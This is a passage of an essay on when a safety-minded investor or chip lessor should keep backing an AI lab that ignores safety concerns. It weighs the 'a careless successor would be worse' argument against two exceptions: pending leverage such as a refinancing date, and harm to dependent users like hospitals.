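A careful backer may also argue that leaving would do harm. If it sells its shares, the buyer may care only about growth, and if the lessor takes its chips back, another lab may use them with less caution. Ruggie's third step partly supports this concern.

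The argument that a careful backer should stay because a careless one would replace it depends on what the careful backer achieves by staying. If it has persuaded the lab to run tests that a successor would drop, it should probably stay. But if it has exhausted its efforts and changed nothing, a careless successor would leave the lab's conduct much as it is. The argument is therefore weakest for backers that have run out of options, which most need a reason to stay. Nearly every backer of every lab could also make this argument, and if all of them accepted it, no lab would ever lose a backer over safety.

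A backer that lacks leverage has reason to delay leaving in two situations. In the first, it can name the date when it will gain leverage. If a lab has to refinance in six months, a bondholder may do more good by waiting than by selling to a buyer who will ask nothing of the lab. In the second, leaving would hurt people who depend on the lab. If a cloud provider's servers run a model that doctors use to read scans, the provider should stay until the hospitals have a replacement, even if it has already concluded that the lab won't change.

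A shareholder can seldom claim either exception. When it sells its shares to another investor, the lab keeps the same servers, staff and cash, and no patient loses anything. Its only argument for staying is that the buyer might be worse, which isn't a sufficient reason if the shareholder has tried every realistic way to influence the lab and has no date to wait for.
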